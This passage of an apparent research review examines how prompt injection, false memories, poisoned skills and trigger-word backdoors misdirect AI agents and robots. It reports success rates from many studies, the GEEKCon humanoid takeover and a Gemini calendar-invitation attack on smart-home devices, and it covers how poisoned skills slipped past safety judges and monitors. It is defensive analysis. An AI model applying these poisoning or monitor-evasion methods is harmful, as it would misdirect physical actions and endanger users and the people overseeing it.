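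These records did little harm without the backdoored model. In the driving tests with a knowledge base, adding the trigger words changed the accuracy of models without the backdoor by at most six percentage points. BALD's success rates therefore don't apply to a robot whose model came from a trustworthy source.

### Getting an agent to store the false memory itself

Many attackers who can't write to a robot's database can leave text where the robot will read it. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a document could make a software assistant store a false memory about its user. The test used 700 pairs, each made up of a document and a false memory. The documents included news articles, legal filings and code. In 500 pairs, the memory was meant to change how the assistant talked or what it believed about the user. In the other 200, it was meant to change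 the assistant's actions, such as which tools it used.

Each assistant had one of two memory designs. In the first, the model selects what to store by calling a memory tool. In the second, a separate program processes the conversation and selects what to store. The table gives the share of attempts in which the stored memory had the meaning the attacker intended.

| Model | Conversation, memory tool | Conversation, separate program | Actions, memory tool | Actions, separate program |
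|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |

The separate program stored fewer false memories in every row but still stored most of them for four of the six models. The rates also depend on the software around the model. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer false memories when the researchers ran it with documents and memory tools arranged as they are for Claude or Gemini.

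Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public web versions of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored 24 false memories, and Kimi stored 22. The researchers had chosen these attacks from ones that had already succeeded, which explains how Claude could do so much worse here than in the table. The test shows that the attack works on deployed products, but it can't be used to estimate how often the attack succeeds.

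The researchers then tested 400 of the false memories in new sessions without the document. Half of the new tasks were on a topic related to the false memory. The ranges below cover all six models.

| Type of false memory | Later task | Retrieved | Used, once retrieved | All three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Related | 90–95% | 42–85% | 41–74% |
| Conversation | Unrelated | 3–8% | 0–6% | 0–1% |
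| Actions | Related | 94–98% | 60–89% | 3–66% |
| Actions | Unrelated | 13–18% | 6–17% | 0–5% |

The 60–89% range emphasised in the abstract applies only after the assistant has stored the memory and retrieved it for a related task. Measured across all three stages, the attack usually failed when the later task was unrelated. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that a false memory works best when it looks like useful background for the task, such as a preference or a workflow rule, because the model can then follow it and still appear to do what the user asked.

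Multiplying separate rates may also overstate the end-to-end rate. In their figures for GPT-5.4 on related action tasks, the three rates multiply to 79%, but the highest end-to-end rate for any model was 66%.

### Commands, false facts and false precedents

The notice about Station 103 contains no request to remember anything. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of poison with explicit commands. They ran the 3,240 test cases in their benchmark, MPBench, on two software agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the language model GPT-OSS-120B.

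The paper reports an average attack success rate of 50.46%, which measures only whether the poison was written to memory. After a successful write, the poison influenced the agent's behaviour in a later, related session 41.05% of the time on average. Both rates varied widely between agents.

| Type of poison | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: used, if stored | HERMES: stored | HERMES: used, if stored |
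|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Command that waits for the user to say yes | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Claim repeated until a summary includes it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| False fact with no command | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| False record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |

Here the rates can be multiplied, because Dash and colleagues measured use only in cases where the write had succeeded. Averaged over the five types of poison, the whole attack worked in about 5% of cases on OpenClaw and 44% on HERMES. (HERMES can also turn its experiences into reusable procedures, which opens a further route for poison.)

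Both agents used the same language model, so the model can't explain the difference. Dash and colleagues attribute it to the memory design. HERMES has a looser policy on what to save, and it loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session. OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model calls a search tool. Thea works more like HERMES, so a false note in its memory file reaches the model without a search.

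The effect of the saving policy was clearest for false facts, of which OpenClaw stored 8.3% and HERMES 64.5%. A robot that readily saves workplace conventions would probably be closer to HERMES, though a different model might change both figures. The researchers delivered some of the poison artificially. For web pages, emails and chat messages, they put the text directly into the model's input and labelled it as untrusted.

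### Five memory systems compared

OpenClaw and HERMES differ in more than their memories. To isolate the effect of memory, Yang and colleagues tested one agent, running on GPT-5.6-Luna, with each of five memory systems. The agent worked through 93 sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, each 3 to 35 sessions long. In the first session, the researchers added the attacker's text to one tool result. They counted how many later tasks included the behaviour the attacker wanted.

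| Memory system | What it keeps | Poison stored | Poison retrieved in later tasks | Obeyed, once retrieved | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, improved wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Memora | Facts linked to original episodes | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 29.8% |
| Letta | Layers, including a core that stays in context | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
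| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti | A graph of entities and relations | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 9.3% |

The retrieval column already includes runs in which the agent stored nothing, so the share of later tasks affected is the retrieval rate times the obedience rate, without multiplying by the storage rate. For A-MEM, that is 89.8% × 23.4%, or 21.0%.

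Four of the five systems stored the poison almost every time, so most of the difference between those four came from retrieval. Graphiti had the lowest retrieval rate because it returns facts about relations rather than the original text. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, Graphiti's memory held an exact copy of the poison, but the facts it returned did not include the poison. Mem0, the fifth system, stored the poison less often, possibly because its language model discarded the poison when it extracted facts from the session.

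The last column gives the results after another model revised the attacker's wording for each memory system, using feedback from practice runs. The gain ranged from about 2 percentage points for Graphiti to 31 for Letta. With Letta, the agent obeyed the original wording in 23.6% of the tasks where it retrieved the poison, and the revised wording in 64.1%.

With the revised wording, the agent carried out the attack during the first session in 4–26% of runs, and the rate was higher in later tasks for every memory system. A test that ended with the first session would have missed much of the effect. A hospital that exposed its robot to a hostile notice and watched only that day's deliveries could wrongly conclude that the notice had no effect.

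Poison can also be copied within memory, because when the agent obeys a poisoned entry, the record of that session may be stored too. With the revised wording, in 37–63% of the sessions in which the agent retrieved poison, it retrieved at least one of these copies, so deleting the original entry may not be enough.

A long history of ordinary use weakened the attack. In another test, the researchers first filled each memory with around 50 harmless conversations. With every system, the agent then obeyed the poison in at most 5.3% of later tasks. Letta, which had been the most vulnerable to the revised wording, had no affected tasks. But with Memora, the affected 5.3% of tasks were spread across so many runs that the attack succeeded at least once in 45.2% of them.

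### Altered images in memory

Robots often store images as well as text. In *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque (2026) attacked the stored images of chat assistants with a method called LUCID. The attacker changes each colour value in an image by at most 16 levels out of 255, which is too little for a person to notice. These changes shift the image's embedding towards that of a different picture chosen by the attacker. When the assistant later retrieves the image, it describes something closer to the attacker's picture. In the paper's example, an assistant remembers a healthy meal as a high-calorie one and gives bad dietary advice.

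The attacker prepares the changes using publicly available vision models and needs no access to the assistant's own models or memory. Across five memory systems, the assistant's answer resembled the attacker's picture in an average of 61.6% of tests. Swapping in the attacker's picture itself worked only slightly better, at 67.9%.

Answer accuracy also fell, but less sharply. With one memory system, a score for correct answers dropped from 0.73 to 0.53. Bouzidi and colleagues explain that the earlier conversation often contained the answer in words, which let the model partly make up for the false image. In a second test, they altered images on new topics, where no earlier text could contradict them. The assistant repeated the false claim in 58.4% of these cases, although the percentages for individual memory systems are consistent with only 16 questions each.

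A robot's camera images may have little text attached, so the robot would have less information for correcting a false image. But a robot photographs the same rooms repeatedly, so it would also have many accurate images to weigh against one altered image. The experiment tested neither situation.

The attacker must also alter the image file before it reaches memory, for example through malicious software between the camera and the agent. An attacker with that much access to a robot may have simpler options. Printing the pattern on an object would not require this access, but a faint printed pattern might not work when seen through a real camera. In a separate test, blurring the images cut the attack's average success rate from 35.9% to 15.6%.

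### From software memory to a robot's memory

None of these experiments used a physical robot, so the claim that poisoned memory would misdirect one is inferred from simulated agents and software. The inference is stronger for some kinds of memory than for others.

Iranmanesh and Liu's stickers put false labels into a simulated robot's temporary map. A map that stored labels and coordinates permanently could hold a false fact but not a command, so MPBench's results for false facts are a better guide to maps than its results for commands. A file of household preferences is different because it holds sentences, and a sentence such as "leave parcels with the neighbour" is both a preference and an instruction.

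An attacker may find it easier to get a false memory retrieved by a robot than by a chat assistant. The attacks in *Hidden in Memory* mostly failed when the later task was unrelated to the false memory, but almost every task a delivery robot receives is related to a false note about where packages go. A household robot has more varied work, but it will probably look up the stored location of the mug whenever someone asks for the mug.

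When a robot uses its memories, it has an advantage over most software agents because it can check some of them against the physical world. If its memory wrongly places a mug in the bedroom, the robot will drive there and see that the mug is missing. The trip is wasted, but the robot can then correct the entry if its designers let new observations override old records.

The camera can't correct a false preference in the same way. Suppose the robot has a poisoned memory that the family wants medicine left on the hall table, where a small child can reach it. The robot will find the table where it expects to, put the medicine down and record a successful delivery. Nothing it sees contradicts the memory, because the family's wishes aren't visible. Only a person can correct the error, and that may not happen until someone notices the medicine.

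Many memories fall between these two cases. If a robot remembers the wrong bottle as the cleaning fluid, it will find that bottle where it expects to, so looking again confirms the location but not the contents. Reading the label might help, unless the attacker has changed that too. A false record that a corridor is blocked could last even longer. The robot's camera could quickly disprove it, but the robot plans routes around the corridor and so never looks.

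## How poisoned experience becomes a lasting skill, and whether it can be removed

A robot that follows the false notice about Station 103 also records the request, the route it took, and the package accepted at a counter. If the robot learns from experience, it uses that record as evidence of how to do the job, even if someone takes the notice down the same afternoon.

Agents adapt over months in three main ways. Some store whole episodes and retrieve similar ones as examples to follow, so a new request for a delivery to Station 101 brings back the trip to Station 103. Others use a language model to distil many episodes into a rule or a skill, which is a written procedure that may include code. After several detours, the delivery procedure might give Station 103 as the destination without mentioning a notice. Thea does something similar when it adds a lesson about a tool to that tool's description.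 Developers can also retrain a robot's model on its own logs. The detour is then stored only as small changes to the model's weights, so there is no text to find and delete.

### Imitating stored successes

In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) attacked DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent from the MetaGPT framework that learns by imitation, running on GPT-4o. The attacker supplies a document containing runnable code, such as a software project's README. When the agent runs the code, it builds a memory store of 110 records of past tasks, 10 of them poisoned. The poisoned records describe shortcuts, such as skipping a data check and marking it as passed, and are labelled as validated and safe.

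Srivastava and He then gave the agent 12 ordinary requests. It retrieved 48 records, of which 23 (47.9%) were poisoned, although poisoned records made up only 9% of the store. The agent searches both by shared words and by embedding, so a poisoned record can be retrieved if it matches a request in either way.

The paper also claims that the agent adopts the shortcuts, but it reports only retrieval rates. Retrieval and adoption rates can differ a lot, as Yang and colleagues' comparison of memory systems showed. The attack needs an agent that runs code it finds in a document, and an attacker who can count on that may have simpler ways to do harm. For embodied agents, the closest evidence on imitation still comes from the simulated driving agent in *AgentPoison*, whose memory the researchers poisoned directly.

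Srivastava and He infer from the design that poisoned records persist, because the store is saved to disk and every later session loads it. They didn't test removing the records. Deleting the ten poisoned records should work if the agent has never acted on them. But the agent adds every task it judges successful to the same store, so obeying a poisoned record could leave a copy behind, as it did in Yang and colleagues' tests.

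### From repeated records to a skill

Before an episode can become a skill, a model has to conclude that something in it is worth repeating. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, write one round of this process as

S_{t+1} = S_t ⊕ E(F(T_t), S_t)

where T_t is the pool of task records, F is a filter, E is the language model that writes skills, S_t is the current skill library, and ⊕ merges the update into it. They call their attack PoisonedEvolution and divide it into three stages, all of which come before anyone retrieves or uses the skill:

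- **Inclusion:** the poisoned records pass the filter and reach the model that writes skills.
- **Attribution:** that model credits the attacker's behaviour with the success of the tasks, or blames its absence for their failure.
- **Realization:** the behaviour survives summarising and merging, and appears in the finished skill.

A delivery to Station 103 would probably pass the filter, since it went smoothly. Attribution is less certain, because the model might treat the detour as an accident. Even if it doesn't, realization fails if the finished skill is only to deliver packages to the requested station.

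Chen and colleagues tested the attack mainly on SkillClaw, a system that turns records from many users into skills and shares them with all of those users. The attacker is an ordinary user who can read the skills and contribute records but can't edit the library. When 3 of the 30 records about spreadsheet work were poisoned, the behaviour the attacker wanted entered the skill in 546 of 600 trials (91.0%). The rate ranged from 70% when GPT-5.4 wrote the skills to 100% with two other models. It was 61.5% on a second system, Trace2Skill.

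In a smaller test, the attack succeeded in 5 of 25 trials with one poisoned record among 30, in 21 with two, and in all 25 with three. It also worked more often when the records presented the behaviour as the reason for success. The behaviour then entered the skill in all 25 trials, compared with 8 of 25 when the records included it without linking it to the outcome. A system that learns skills is supposed to keep what recurs and ignore accidents, so an attacker who can make a behaviour recur can use the system's normal learning process to turn it into a skill.

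A notice that stays up in a corridor for a week could supply that repetition. But the attacker in this experiment wrote whole records, including the explanation of why each task succeeded, while someone who puts up a notice controls only one thing the robot sees. Chen and colleagues also used harmless placeholders and checked only the text of the skill, not whether an agent later followed it. They turned off SkillClaw's optional quality checks, which might have rejected some of the poisoned skills.

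### Deleting the records but not the skill

In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens after a cleanup. They fed 65 poisoned records to two systems that learn skills, SkillX and Anything2Skill, both running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The assumed attacker can add records to the learning material but can't access the skill library. The records gave harmful actions an ordinary purpose, for example by describing a transfer of data to an outsider as a backup.

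Distillation made the poison much harder to recognise. A language model used as a safety judge flagged 98.5% of the original records but only 11.4% of the skills that SkillX made from them. With Anything2Skill's document mode, the rate fell from 100% to 44.4%. Much of the difficulty came from the skills' names and documentation. In a sample of SkillX skills, the judge flagged 36.7% when it saw only the content and 10.0% when it also saw the name and documentation. A reviewer may therefore do better reading a skill's steps before its description.

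The reported attack success rates, 56.2% for SkillX and 89.2% for Anything2Skill, measure how often the system selected a skill that the judge or a pattern detector considered harmful. No agent carried out the skills on a live service. The libraries were also unrealistic. For SkillX, 305 of the 356 skills were poisoned. The Anything2Skill library contained only skills made from poisoned records, which helps explain why 95% of ordinary requests to it retrieved one. These rates therefore can't be applied to a robot with a few bad skills among hundreds of good ones.

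Ying and colleagues tested cleanup on SkillX with 25 tasks. With the poisoned records present, the system selected a harmful skill in 10 tasks (40%). After they deleted the records, it did so in 8 (32%). The paper's figure of 80% for attacks that persisted is 8 out of 10. Deleting the records didn't change the skill library, so the difference of two tasks may be chance variation between runs rather than a partial repair.

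The sample is small, but the result is unsurprising because SkillX stores its skills separately from the records, and the cleanup did not link a deleted record to the skills made from it. Placing a poisoned record directly in the model's input worked more often, in 17 of the 25 tasks, but that attack stops working once the record is deleted.

### True records and a false lesson

A skill can be wrong even if every record behind it is true. Suppose Station 101 was closed for cleaning on several mornings, and the robot correctly took Station 101's packages to Station 103. If the resulting skill includes the new destination but not the closure that justified it, the robot will misdirect packages on mornings when Station 101 is open.

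*SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of overgeneralisation into an attack. The attacker chooses 15 verified successes and attaches notes to them, but can't alter what the agent did or whether the task succeeded. The attack first selects tasks in which the target behaviour occurred naturally and affected the result. It then adds explanations that credit the behaviour with the success. Finally, it combines examples from different types of task, which makes the system more likely to keep the behaviour as a general rule and drop the conditions that made it correct.

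They tested this with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on two systems, AutoSkill and Trace2Skill. To calculate the attack success rate (ASR), they took the questions that the agent answered correctly without an attack and measured the share it got wrong under attack in a way that could be traced to the target behaviour.

| Task | AutoSkill, 15 records | Trace2Skill, 15 records | Trace2Skill, 5 records |
|---|---|---|---|
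| Whether one sentence follows from another | 73.7% | 71.1% | 34.0% |
| Whether two sentences mean the same | 17.9% | 95.7% | 23.5% |
| Writing data-analysis code | 30.6% | 36.6% | 13.8% |

The attacker appears to have supplied all 15 records the agent learned from, a much larger share than the 3 in 30 in PoisonedEvolution. The most successful attack would also be easy to notice, because the agent's accuracy on that task fell from 78.6% to 3.8%. The paper lists no experiment in which the source records were deleted afterwards, so it provides no evidence about cleanup.

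Zhang and colleagues also retested SkillJack and PoisonedEvolution in 36 small trials. Only 3 trials produced a skill with the complete target behaviour, and in 24 the systems rejected the poison on safety grounds. But in the paper's main comparison, PoisonedEvolution reached 93.6% on one task with Trace2Skill, the system that had rejected it in all nine of its small trials. Success seems to depend heavily on the behaviour the attacker wants and the form of the records, so none of these rates describes skill learning in general.

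Genuine records can also mislead an agent through their selection and order, which fact-checking each record would not catch. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared memories formed from the same pool of experiences and found that an agent's behaviour could change depending on which experiences the system kept and, with some ways of updating memory, the order in which it merged them.

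### A trigger word in the training data

The evidence on retraining comes from a real robot. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) used an SO-101, a low-cost arm, to pick up a toy brick and place it on a black square. They trained smolVLA, the small vision-language-action model that controlled the arm, on 320 recorded demonstrations plus zero, one or three poisoned ones. In each poisoned demonstration, the instruction contained a trigger word and the recorded actions held the arm in one fixed position.

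Each of the three models attempted the task 120 times, 90 of them with the trigger word in the instruction.

| Poisoned demonstrations added | Success without the trigger word | Success with the trigger word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | about 50% | 0% |

With three poisoned demonstrations, the arm went to the fixed position and did nothing useful. With one, it still moved roughly as it should but rarely finished the task. The first row shows that the odd trigger word alone confused even the unpoisoned model, so the fall from 50% to 6.7% can't all be due to the poison. An ordinary test without the trigger word would have found no difference between the three models.

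This experiment demonstrates data poisoning, not prompt injection. Bühler and Schutera wrote the false demonstrations, including the arm's actions, directly into the training set, which an attacker cannot do by putting up a sign. For a sign to have a similar effect, the robot would first have to obey it. The system would then have to keep the episode, accept it as a success and use it for training, with the user's original request as the instruction. Even then, the sign would be visible in the images, so the model might learn to follow such signs rather than to always drive to Station 103. Bühler and Schutera tested none of these steps, so a path from injected text to training data has to be shown separately.

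Deleting the poisoned demonstrations wouldn't change a model that had already learned from them. Repair would have been fairly easy in this experiment because all three models started from the same clean base model, so the researchers could have retrained from there. But a robot that has been trained on its own logs over dozens of updates may have no obvious clean version to return to.

### Checks, labels and quarantine

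The arm is the only physical robot in any of these experiments. The attacks on skills used software tasks, and the proposed remedies were tested only on software agents or not at all.

A poisoned record can first be stopped before the agent stores it. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows the limits of relying on that step, since its poisoned text survived the extraction and rewriting that memory systems apply, with success rates of up to 95%. The finished skill can be checked later, but poisoned skills can be disguised, as SkillJack showed. Safety review blocked only 9.2% of the poisoned SkillX skills, although the rate of harmful selections in a 15-task trial was then only 6.7%. Both rates can be low because the study defines success as selecting a skill that the detectors flag, and the review removes such skills.

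Ying and colleagues also tried a monitor that blocks risky actions as they happen. It stopped every attack in the same 15 tasks on SkillX, but with its original 16 patterns, the attack success rate on Anything2Skill was still 85%. After seeing what the monitor missed, the researchers expanded the list to 54 patterns, which lowered the rate to 20%. A delivery robot would be harder to monitor this way, since driving to Station 103 looks like any other delivery.

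Source labels could show whether a record came from the agent's own work. Srivastava and He propose that the agent sign each record after a successful task and ignore unsigned ones. This would exclude the records in their attack, which came from a document, but not the record of the robot's trip to Station 103, because the robot did make the trip and would sign the record correctly. Chen and colleagues make the same point about skills, which come from the authorised system even if an attacker shaped the evidence behind them.

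They suggest checking instead whether the evidence for a skill comes from independent sources. Their trial gate requires support from at least three users and three separate groups of records, and rejects a skill if one source dominates. It blocked all 25 poisoned skills whose evidence came from one group and accepted the one genuine skill they tried. An attacker with several accounts might still get past it. In a hospital, ten robots could pass the same notice and be counted as ten independent sources, so the gate would have to count notices rather than robots.

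A quarantine would hold a new skill back for a trial period. Chen and colleagues recommend releasing skills in stages and keeping old versions so that operators can reverse a change, but they tested neither. A skill that froze the arm would go unnoticed during the trial unless someone happened to use the trigger word, and a wrong destination would go unnoticed unless someone compared the delivery with the original request.

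Expiry suits temporary facts, such as a station closure. If the note about Station 103 expired at midnight, it couldn't misdirect a package a month later. But a skill written from it that afternoon would need to expire then too, and a system that renewed notes after each successful use might keep renewing the false one.

### Fading suspicious memories

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, an October 2026 paper, describes a way to repair a memory that is already poisoned. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, give each record a weight between 0 and 1, which their method, DREAM, multiplies by the record's similarity to a request when it ranks records for retrieval. Between tasks, DREAM adds a little random noise to every record's embedding and measures how stable the record is. If a record scores well below average, its weight shrinks:

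w_i(t+1) = w_i(t) · exp(−λ_i(t)), where λ_i(t) = λ_0(1 + k s_i(t))(1 − c_i(t))

Here s_i is how suspicious record i has become and c_i is how useful it has been in past tasks, both from 0 to 1. λ_0 and k set the speed of fading. Stable and useful records regain weight. DREAM deletes nothing, so a record that it wrongly scores as suspicious can recover.

DREAM cut the success rate of the *AgentPoison* attack from 100% to 2.1% on an agent that answers questions about health records, and the agent's accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 70.8% to 85.0%. DREAM also cut the success rate of an attack that plants records through ordinary conversation from 90.7% to 1.6%. Liu and colleagues also tested DREAM on question answering and on a team of software agents, but not on a robot.

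The usefulness term could protect a false note that leads to smooth deliveries. With λ_0 = 0.4 and k = 10, which worked well in the paper's tests on the health-record agent, a record rated fully suspicious keeps about 1% of its weight after one round if its usefulness is 0. It keeps 64% if its usefulness is 0.9, and all of it if its usefulness is 1. The noise test may not rate the false note as very suspicious, because it measures how stable the note's embedding is, not whether the note is true. Two notes that differ only in a station number would have very similar embeddings. As written, the rules also fade a stable record that has rarely proved useful, which on a robot might be an emergency procedure.

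DREAM works on records that compete for retrieval. It would have no effect on a file that the robot loads in full at the start of every task, such as Thea's memory file, or on a skill that the system has already written from a faded record.

### What a robot's log would need to hold

To undo a poisoned skill, an operator has to find everything that depends on the notice that poisoned it. The log would therefore need to record the text the robot read, where it read it, and which memories, skills and tool replies were in the model's input during each task.

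Chen and colleagues would record, for every version of a skill, the episodes that support or contradict it, who contributed them, which version of the system wrote the skill, and exactly what changed. Ying and colleagues also want each record linked to the skills derived from it, so that deleting the record prompts a review of those skills. A robot that learns by retraining would also need saved copies of its model, each with a list of the episodes used to train it.

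With such a log, the operator could find the tasks in which the robot saw the notice, the skills that drew on those tasks, and the later tasks that used those skills. The later tasks are easy to miss because, once the skill names Station 103, the robot goes there without seeing any notice. Each delivery then looks like new, independent evidence for the skill. Chen and colleagues warn about this loop, but their experiments stop after one round of learning.

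After a few months, the search might lead to most of the robot's records, including useful lessons about doors and lifts. Instead of deleting them all, the operator could restore the last version of the skill from before the notice and distil it again without the affected deliveries. If the new version sends packages to Station 101, the old evidence for Station 103 probably came from the notice. The log also has to show where the robot left each package, so that the operator can recover any that went to the wrong place.

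## Demonstrations on commercial products and surveys of the research

The owner of a commercial robot rarely has such a log and can't choose the robot's model, tools or permissions. An attacker is also limited to what the manufacturer shipped. In 2025, security researchers demonstrated prompt injection on a commercial humanoid and on Google's Gemini assistant. Both demonstrations show what an injected instruction can make a real product do, though neither gives a success rate that can be compared with those from simulators.

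### A spoken command at GEEKCon

At the GEEKCon security contest in Shanghai in late 2025, attackers spoke to an internet-connected humanoid robot and took full control of it through a flaw in its built-in language-model agent. According to Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025), the robot then infected a second, offline robot in less than three minutes. On the attackers' command, the hacked robot walked up to a mannequin and punched it to the ground. A trade-press summary, OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks*, also reports the spread to an offline robot.

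Press coverage credits the demonstration to DARKNAVY, a security firm based in Singapore and Shanghai. The closest account from the firm's researchers is *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk by Qu, Xu and Xiao at the Chaos Communication Congress in Hamburg that December. They report that one spoken or typed sentence made the agent on a Unitree humanoid run code with root privileges, which give full control of the operating system. Their abstract confirms the first step of the GEEKCon attack, but it doesn't mention the contest or an infection passing from one robot's agent to another robot.

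heise's *39C3*, a news report on the talk, explains that the Unitree G1 uses ChatGPT's language model to interpret voice commands and turn them into actions. The injected sentences made it execute system commands instead. From there, the attackers could also intercept the video from the robot's head camera.

This was direct prompt injection. If a robot accepts commands from any voice, though, a passer-by can use the user's channel too.

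The attack required both that the model follow the attacker's sentence and that the agent have permission to run system commands as root. Granting that permission was an ordinary mistake in assigning privileges. An agent limited to functions such as walking and waving might still have obeyed the sentence, but it could only have made the robot perform one of those actions.

In the simulated kitchen, the planner itself carried out the hostile goal, so a check on its actions could have stopped the damage. An attacker with root access doesn't need the planner and may be able to switch off such a check. The punch at GEEKCon came after the takeover, so it doesn't show that the language model would have followed an instruction to hit someone.

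### Flaws that required no language model

Most of the weaknesses researchers have found in Unitree's robots do not involve prompts. The table separates the voice attack from four others.

| Route | Weakness | Requires the language model? |
|---|---|---|
| Voice agent | The model obeys an injected sentence, and the agent can run commands as root | Yes |
| Radio remote control | No encryption, and a two-byte code that an attacker can guess | No |
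| Remote access | The password often follows from the serial number | No |
| Cloud management service | A flaw allows takeover of any G1 connected to the internet | No |
| Wi-Fi set-up over Bluetooth | Text entered as a Wi-Fi setting can run as a root command | No |

A two-byte code has only 65,536 possible values, so a program can try them all. heise reports that Unitree can fix the radio weakness only in its next generation of hardware.

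Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed the Bluetooth flaw in September 2025. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* explains that it affects two models of robot dog and two humanoids, and that an infected robot could automatically find and take over others within Bluetooth range. GCVE's vulnerability record, *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), classifies the flaw as command injection. Command injection has a similar name to prompt injection, but programmers can reliably fix this flaw, as they can SQL injection, by making the set-up software treat the Wi-Fi setting strictly as data.

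A flaw of this kind probably explains how the second robot at GEEKCon was compromised. Fanatical Futurist attributes the infection to near-field communication (NFC), which normally works over only a few centimetres, while OODA Loop mentions only short-range wireless signals. Neither source identifies the flaw. A Bluetooth attack would fit both the short range and the lack of an internet connection, but this is an inference.

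If it is right, the second robot didn't need to hear or read an instruction. The demonstration would then show that keeping a robot offline doesn't protect it from an infected neighbour. It would not show prompt injection spreading from one planner to another, as unsafe behaviour did in Huang, Liu and colleagues' simulated warehouse.

Later research on the G1 also found that an attack could pass from one robot to another. Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* reports that the researcher Laflamme tested a Bluetooth attack on two robots in the same room, so how far it would spread in a larger group is unknown. Unitree patched a related flaw in its cloud service within about two months of his report.

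*Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes another DARKNAVY demonstration, which is easy to confuse with the one at GEEKCon. Qu took control of a Unitree humanoid in about a minute. The robot stopped responding to its controller and rushed towards the reporter, swinging its fist. Xiao explained that the attacker first gains remote control and then bypasses the official controller to drive the motors directly. The article doesn't mention a voice command or the language-model agent, so it is evidence about robot security in general, not prompt injection. The boxing punches that heise describes from the Hamburg talk came from altered firmware.

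The DARKNAVY researchers say more than 50,000 G1s have been sold, so a weakness in the robot's agent could affect many machines. The demonstrations establish that prompt injection can give an attacker root access to a commercial humanoid, which no simulator could show. But none of these accounts reports how many sentences the researchers tried or how often the successful one worked, so it is unclear whether a stranger could gain access on the first attempt in a noisy corridor.

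### A calendar invitation that operates a boiler

*Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), by Nassi, Cohen and Yair, describes attacks on Google's Gemini assistant that are closer to the notice about Station 103. They require no break-in, because the assistant's tools work as designed and the attacker only supplies text for one of them to return. Gemini can read a user's calendar and, through Google Home, operate lights, shutters and other connected devices. The smart-home attack has four steps:

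1. The attacker sends the user a calendar invitation whose title contains an instruction for Gemini.
2. The user asks Gemini about upcoming events. Gemini calls its calendar tool, and the tool's reply includes the title.
3. The instruction stays in the conversation. It asks Gemini to operate a device after the user's next ordinary reply, such as a word of thanks.
4. The user replies, and Gemini calls the Google Home tool.

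In an apartment, the researchers used this kind of attack to turn off the lights, open the shutters and switch on a boiler when the user had asked only about the calendar.

The calendar tool supplied the attacker's text, and the home tool could act on it. Neither tool is dangerous by itself, but Gemini had access to both in one conversation. The conversation also served as short-term memory, carrying the instruction from the calendar reply to a later turn, when the user might no longer connect the two. The smart-home attack didn't need long-term memory, but in a separate type of attack, the researchers planted false information in Gemini's long-term memory, much as Pulipaka and colleagues later did with other assistants.

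Nassi and colleagues demonstrated 14 scenarios, including spam, phishing and streaming video of the user without permission. They rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical, using a risk assessment that combines likelihood and severity. The figure is not the share of attacks that succeeded.

The researchers reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Before they published, Google introduced new defences, including user confirmation for sensitive actions and classifiers to detect injected instructions. Google told WIRED that malicious hackers had not exploited the flaws. When the researchers reassessed the threats with the defences in place, the ratings fell to between very low and medium.

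The smart-home experiment with Gemini shows a tool's reply causing a physical effect in a commercial product, which the tests of desktop MCP clients didn't. A smart home differs from a robot, though, because Gemini didn't have to find the boiler, move towards it or handle it, and each device could do only a few fixed things. A hospital robot that looked up a ward schedule before each delivery could receive an instruction in the same way, inside the title of an appointment.

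Google's confirmation requests would be harder to apply to that robot. A user can reasonably approve each use of a boiler. But Thea took 13 turns to fetch one drink, and a user asked to approve every step would soon stop reading the requests.

### No known attack on a robot in ordinary use

As of early October 2026, there appears to be no public report of a malicious prompt injection against a robot in ordinary use. The known cases are experiments or demonstrations by researchers. Qiao's article mentions two accidents: an out-of-control robot injured a person's foot, and a four-legged robot ran into children at a conference in Beijing. It doesn't describe either as an attack.

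This absence is some evidence against a large campaign of visible, destructive attacks, which journalists would probably have noticed. It is much weaker evidence against smaller attacks, partly because few people would recognise one. A robot that takes a package to the wrong station appears to have made an ordinary mistake. Even though Iranmanesh and Liu placed the hostile stickers themselves, they could clearly attribute a failure to the stickers in only a small share of their simulated episodes. To trace a failure to an attack, a hospital would have to work out what the robot had read, perhaps weeks earlier, and the sign might be gone.

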